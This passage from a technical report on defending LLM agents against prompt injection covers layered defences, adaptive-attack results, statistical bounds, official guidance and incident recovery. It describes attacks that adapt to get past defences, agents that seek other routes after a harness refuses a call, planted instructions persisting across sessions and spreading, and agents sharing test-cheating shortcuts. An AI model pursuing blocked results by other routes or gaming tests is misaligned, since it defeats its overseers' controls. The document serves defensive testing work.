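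The scheduling agent can safely use the patient's department, but the reminder agent could reveal private information by including it in a text message. If the message combines a first name, a phone number and "oncology", anyone who picks up the phone can see that the patient may have cancer. The reminder should therefore mention only the clinic and the time.

The booking number lets the agents send each other shorter messages. In the healthcare workflows that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent gave the user a confirmation that leaked no private data, but sent the patient's complete medical record to the verification agent. Under this policy, the scheduling agent would send only the booking number and the proposed date. The insurance agent would use the number to look up the other fields in its column, with credentials that give it access to nothing else.

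The harness can enforce this by giving each message a fixed form and rejecting any extra field. A free-text field would let private data leak again, so the clinic should leave it out or have a model judge check what agents write in it. Patients will also share more than the agent needs. If one writes "not Wednesday, I have chemotherapy", the harness should store only "not Wednesday" as the patient's availability, and keep the original message out of the logs and away from the other agents.

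The policy will sometimes withhold something the task requires. An insurer might ask for the diagnosis before it approves a visit. The insurance agent should then ask a staff member to release that one field for that one booking. If the same request keeps coming up, the clinic should change the policy.

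## Testing the defences and judging whether they suffice

The team has to test the travel agent as a whole system, with the model, harness, tools and settings it plans to use. Even if the guardrail, sandbox and privacy filter each do well in separate tests, a reviewer deciding whether to approve the agent won't know whether the three work together, or whether the agent can still book a trip when all of them are on.

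### A test procedure

The test should run in a sandbox, with invented data and accounts that can't spend real money. It has six steps:

1. State what the attacker can change, what they know and how often they can try. For the travel agent, the attacker might control a hotel's web page, know every defence in use and have 100 attempts, but have no access to the harness.
2. Run ordinary tasks and attacks on the undefended system.
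3. Add one measure at a time, keeping the model, tasks, attacks and other settings the same.
4. Test the full combination, then remove one measure at a time.
5. For every run, record whether the attack succeeded, whether the agent finished the user's task, what the run cost, how long it took and how many approvals it needed.
6. Repeat the test after any change of model, harness, tool or protocol version.

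Testing the undefended system shows whether the attacks work at all. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks every call against permission rules. In one group of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent because the small model used ignored the planted instructions, so those tasks couldn't show whether Progent helps.

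Retesting is necessary because a defence that works with one model may fail with another. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate a simulated control room. The same guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Bai and colleagues' tests showed that changing the harness can matter as much.

The team also needs tests that span several sessions. Chu surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The team can run its own test by planting a harmless instruction, restarting the agent several times and checking whether it ever acts on the instruction.

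### Defences that interfere with one another

Security advice usually favours several layers of defence, but layers can also break one another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested 13 defences alone and in combination on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Each set-up had 40 ordinary runs and 240 runs with an attack:

| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
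|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% |
| Delimiters and a tool filter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% |
| A call checker and a text cleaner | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Text marking, two text cleaners and a call checker | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

The set-up with four defences had as low an attack success rate as any, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Attack success alone is not enough to judge it, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse.

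The delimiters and the tool filter worked much better together than apart. Under attack, the agent completed 48.3% of tasks with the delimiters alone and 52.9% with the filter alone, both worse than with no defence. A team that tested each measure separately might have rejected both. The pair also used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

Chen and colleagues traced all 38 failures of the four-defence set-up on ordinary tasks. A single defence caused 6, interactions between defences caused 30, and the cause of the other 2 was unclear. In another combination, a defence that marks untrusted text added characters to a file's number, so the file tool couldn't find the file. Exempting file numbers from the marking fixed this.

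A similar repair to the four-defence set-up, which recorded where cleaned text had come from, raised task completion from 5% to 35%. No fixed attack succeeded afterwards either. But in 12.5% of attacked runs, the agent now made calls that could change something, compared with none before the repair. Some of those calls were probably legitimate, and the earlier figure was zero partly because the agent couldn't act.

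A defence can stop working when combined with others, and this can easily go unnoticed. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a test that stacked four defences for an agent's memory. One of them lost access to the stored memories and failed on every question. The bug was found because it crashed the program, and the paper notes that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. Logging what each defence receives and returns makes such failures easier to find.

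### Measuring what each layer contributes

An attack can fail because the model refuses to carry it out or because the harness blocks it. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't tell a team which layer to strengthen. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded all the traffic between harness and model and sorted each attack into one of four outcomes:

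| Outcome | What stopped the attack | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | The model, before any harmful step | 451 | 50.1% |
| Partly run | The model, after some harmful steps | 124 | 13.8% |
| Blocked | The harness, after the model had complied | 82 | 9.1% |
| Succeeded | Nothing | 243 | 27.0% |

The 900 runs covered three kinds of attack, three harnesses and five models, with 20 runs of each combination. A model classified every run twice, and people settled the 94 cases where the two classifications differed or were inconclusive. Han chose the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, so the share of runs with each outcome doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

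The 9.1% doesn't measure the harness's strength by itself, because most attacks never reached the point where the harness could block them. If $C$ is the number of blocked attacks and $D$ the number that succeeded, the share that the harness stopped once the model had complied is

$$\frac{C}{C+D} = \frac{82}{82+243} \approx 25\%$$

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Two systems each face 100 attacks, and 10 succeed against each:

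| Outcome | Cautious model, weak harness | Compliant model, strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 10 |
| Partly run | 5 | 5 |
| Blocked | 5 | 75 |
| Succeeded | 10 | 10 |
| Share the harness stopped after the model complied | 33% | 88% |

Suppose the company with the weak harness switches to a cheaper model that refuses only 10 attacks and stops partway through another 5, leaving the harness to handle the other 85. If the harness still stops a third of those, about 57 attacks will succeed instead of 10, an increase the company could not have predicted from the original success rate.

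The harness can also affect whether the model refuses. In Han's tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time with Hermes, 24% with OpenClaw and 45% with Claude Code, which was running other companies' models. Hermes adds a warning that messages from other agents are untrusted. When Han replaced this warning with neutral wording, the success rate of one attack on one model rose from 0% to 60%. Adding a warning to tool descriptions lowered the success rate from 95% to 0%, and adding one to stored memories lowered it from 35% to 0%.

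These effects are large, but each comes from only 20 runs per condition. Han also picked the combination with the widest gap between harnesses, so the effect is probably smaller elsewhere. A real attacker might also adapt to the warnings, which the attacks in this test didn't do.

A team can test the harness without any attack by having a script submit forbidden tool calls directly, as if the model had already obeyed the attacker. Kim's team made the same assumption when testing Flowsh. If the harness stops every such call, a less cautious model won't weaken that protection.

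### Blocks that hide earlier failures

When the harness blocks the last step of an attack, the success rate is zero even if nothing stopped the earlier steps. This happened in one of Han's combinations of harness and model, OpenClaw with Kimi K2.7 Code, where one kind of attack never succeeded in 20 runs although the model carried out at least part of it every time. With the same model in Claude Code, the same attack succeeded in all 20 runs.

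Han found that after the harness refused a call, models often tried to reach the same result by another route. The harness therefore has to cover every route to a forbidden result, and a test that ends at the first refusal will miss any routes left open.

The earlier steps can also cause harm on their own. In the AgentWorm tests, command restrictions stopped the attacker's action but barely affected the spread. The team should therefore record separately whether the agent stored the planted text, proposed a harmful call, ran it, or sent the text to another agent.

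### Attackers who adapt

Most fixed test sets predate the defences researchers now test on them. Developers can tune a defence to the attacks in these sets, and newer models may have seen those attacks in training. A real attacker can study the defence first and change the attack until it works. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), frontier models have largely solved the fixed benchmarks since autumn 2025, so a low attack success rate on them is now weak evidence that a defence works.

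In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported that none of 12 published defences held up against attackers who adapted to them (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to more than 95% against two of the defences, one that marks text by its source and another that repeats the user's request. In a competition with over 500 participants, people got past the defences in every scenario.

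Later studies found smaller but still substantial increases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the most successful attack on each of several defences, while *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks automatically. The table compares their results with those of the studies already described:

| Study | Defence tested | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
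|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 published defences | Near zero for most | Above 90% for most |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Several defences, with Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| *AutoDojo* | PIGuard, a classifier, with GPT-4o mini | 0% | 28.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent, with Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Three combinations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0–0.4% | 8.0–11.0% |

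The rows aren't directly comparable, because the attackers had different knowledge and budgets, and most of the models are small or old. Still, the direction is the same in all but one row.

Progent, which enforces its rules outside the model, is the exception. That fits the argument for such defences, but Narisetty and colleagues tried only one kind of adapted attack, and they think the changes meant to get past Progent may have made it less persuasive to the agent. With Progent in this test, the agent also completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack instead of 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

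The extra layers also gained little in the newest figures, from Chen and colleagues in November 2026. Adapted attacks succeeded 8% of the time against both the four-defence set-up and the one with only delimiters and a tool filter, although agents completed far more work with just those two defences. In a separate automated search with at most five attempts per task, Chen and colleagues found at least one successful attack on each of the three combinations they tested.

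A search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove a system is safe either. *RAISED* reports an attempt to adapt attacks to its own defence, in which the search program never received a signal that would have helped it improve. The paper declines to count this as evidence of robustness. A test report should therefore give the search budget and show that the same search can break a weaker system.

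Fixed tests are still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken a defence, because they need few resources and are easy to repeat. In tests that inform the approval decision, the testers should know the defences, see the results of their attempts and be free to change their attacks.

### What zero successes show

Suppose no attack succeeds in 20 trials. If the true success rate were 1%, a team would still see this result 82% of the time. An upper bound $p$ on the true rate, with 95% confidence, comes from finding the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

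$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Han uses a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, which gives an upper limit of about 16% for 20 trials. By either method, 20 trials are too few to distinguish a very good defence from one that fails one time in ten.

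The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Running one attack 100 times tests the defence thoroughly against that attack but gives little evidence about others. For APPA's 1,320 runs without a successful attack, the bound is 0.2% if each run counts as an independent trial, but 6.6% if each of the 44 task designs counts as only one trial.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The four-defence set-up stopped all 240 fixed attacks, which gave a bound of 1.2%, but 8 of 100 adapted attacks then got through. A team facing attackers who adapt should calculate the bound from adapted attacks.

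Before testing, the team should decide what attack success rate it can accept, based on how much harm one successful attack would do. A 3% rate may be tolerable for an attack that makes the agent reveal a hotel preference, but even 0.1% may be too high for one that empties a travel account. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a successful attack, which few teams can run. Blocking such harmful actions in the harness or requiring approval for them is more practical.

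### What official and industry guidance asks for

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025, lists the ten main risks for agents: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. OWASP (2025) says the list drew on more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Reviewers can use it to check that they have left nothing out, but the ranking is based on expert judgment rather than measured frequencies.

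Government advice is more specific about controls. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The same month, the NSA published separate advice, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

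The agencies tell deployers to align agent controls with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Zero Trust Architecture, which holds that a user or program shouldn't get access just because it is inside the network. This supports checking every request and giving each agent its own identity, but NIST wrote the architecture for computer networks in general, and it doesn't address planted instructions.

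The joint guidance and the NSA's advice agree on the need for least privilege, isolation, an inventory of approved components and detailed logs. OWASP has a similar principle, "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. The evidence for limiting access is good, but the tests of read-only access and strict sandboxes showed that such limits can also prevent much of the useful work.

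The agencies also want tool descriptions to avoid persuasive language, and Faghih and colleagues' tests of reworded descriptions directly support this.

Other recommendations go beyond the evidence:

- *Overlapping layers.* The agencies recommend several layers of control. The results from Chen and colleagues show that this can help or can make an agent useless, depending on the combination.
- *Filters for malicious text.* The agencies recommend prompt injection filters, and the NSA suggests scanning outputs for forbidden keywords. Both can stop careless attacks, but filters have done badly against attackers who adapt, and keyword searches miss paraphrases.
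- *Approval by several agents.* The agencies suggest this for actions with moderate stakes but cite no test of it. Copies of one model often make the same choice, so their agreement may add little.
- *Signed messages.* The NSA recommends signatures to show that nobody has altered a message. They don't help if a legitimate agent signs a message containing a planted instruction.

The guidance also has gaps. None of OWASP's ten headings covers private data that honest agents share too widely. The agencies ask for red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but in their advice on it they don't set a number of trials or say that the testers should know the defences. The NSA raised its concerns about sessions before the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions.

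Some risks may have no established defence. Chu sorted attacks by the part of the system they target and how long they take to act. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of those seven.

The agencies' most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. A travel agent that handles passport numbers and payments and the clinic's booking system both go beyond this. A company that accepts such uses needs stronger evidence than the guidance alone can provide.

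### Logging, stopping and recovering

Some attacks will succeed despite the defences, so the team also has to test how it would detect them and recover. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Investigators will also need the versions of the model, harness and tool descriptions, the taint labels, and each decision by a guardrail or a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise preventing agents from writing to the logs, since a hijacked agent could erase the evidence.

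Exact parameters can include private data, and logs were among the leakiest channels in the privacy tests. The travel company could log the booking number and keep the passport number in a separate, encrypted record that only investigators can open. Hashing the passport number isn't enough, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also called for live monitoring, alerts and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Closing the chat window may not be enough, because a program that the agent started can keep running and a stolen credential works without the agent. A full stop has four parts:

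1. The harness refuses all new tool calls, and an administrator ends every process the agent started.
2. Each service revokes the agent's credentials. The NSA warns that MCP doesn't specify how servers should revoke tokens, so the team has to check this for each server. If a server can't revoke them, a short expiry time limits the damage.
3. The team saves the logs, memory and files for investigation before changing anything.
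4. The team restores the agent from a backup made before it first read the harmful text. The first visible damage is too late a cut-off, because planted text can wait in memory for weeks.

Restoring an old backup also brings back flaws that were fixed after it was made, so the team has to reinstall those fixes before reconnecting the agent. It must also quarantine any documents the agent wrote after the backup. Restoring a backup does not reverse emails or payments the agent has already sent.

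A drill can test whether a team can stop a compromised agent and restore it safely. The team plants a harmless marker in the agent's memory, starts a long task and orders a stop halfway through. It then measures how long services keep accepting the agent's calls, checks whether the old credentials still work, restores the agent and watches over several restarts to see whether the marker returns.

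### A review table

A reviewer can use the following table to ask for evidence on each failure. An empty cell in the team's answer means the measure is missing or untested.

| Failure | Required measure | Where it is enforced | Test that shows it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned tool call | Comparison of important calls with the request; confirmation before irreversible actions | Guardrail between the model and the tools | Unclear requests and ordinary mistakes, counting both missed calls and unnecessary interruptions | Wrong text in an otherwise correct call; misjudged consent |
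| Planted instruction that triggers a call | Least privilege; information-flow rules | Harness, sandbox and network proxy | A script that submits forbidden calls, then adapted attacks on the whole system | Wrong labels; careless approvals; false statements to the user |
| Flaw in the shared protocol | Inventory; fixed launch commands; separate credentials; fast updates | Host settings, gateway and login services | An attempt by the agent to change its own connections; switching off one server while the rest keep working | Unknown flaws that affect many systems at once |
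| Compromised dependency | Approved registry; pinning of code and text; renewed approval | Installer and harness | A small change to an approved package and to a tool description, both of which the harness should reject | Harm already in the approved version; new code on remote servers |
| Planted instructions that spread | Sealed settings; memory checks; reduced powers after untrusted reading | Harness and file storage | A harmless marker, followed through storage, restarts and messages | Routes that the harness doesn't monitor; messages a person approves by mistake |
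| Cheating that spreads | Hidden tests; sharing of finished work only after a trusted check | Grading system and shared record | Comparison of teams with and without a planted cheat in the record | Agents that find the same shortcut independently |
| Private data passed too widely | Field-by-field disclosure policy; fixed message formats | Harness, for messages, memory, tool calls and logs | Invented private details, with a search for exact copies and paraphrases in every channel | Missed paraphrases; facts that others can infer from permitted data |
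| Any failure that gets past the defences | Protected logs; stop control; credential revocation; clean backups | Harness, login services and backup system | A timed drill that ends with a restored agent and no trace of the marker | Data already sent; payments already made; copies nobody has found |
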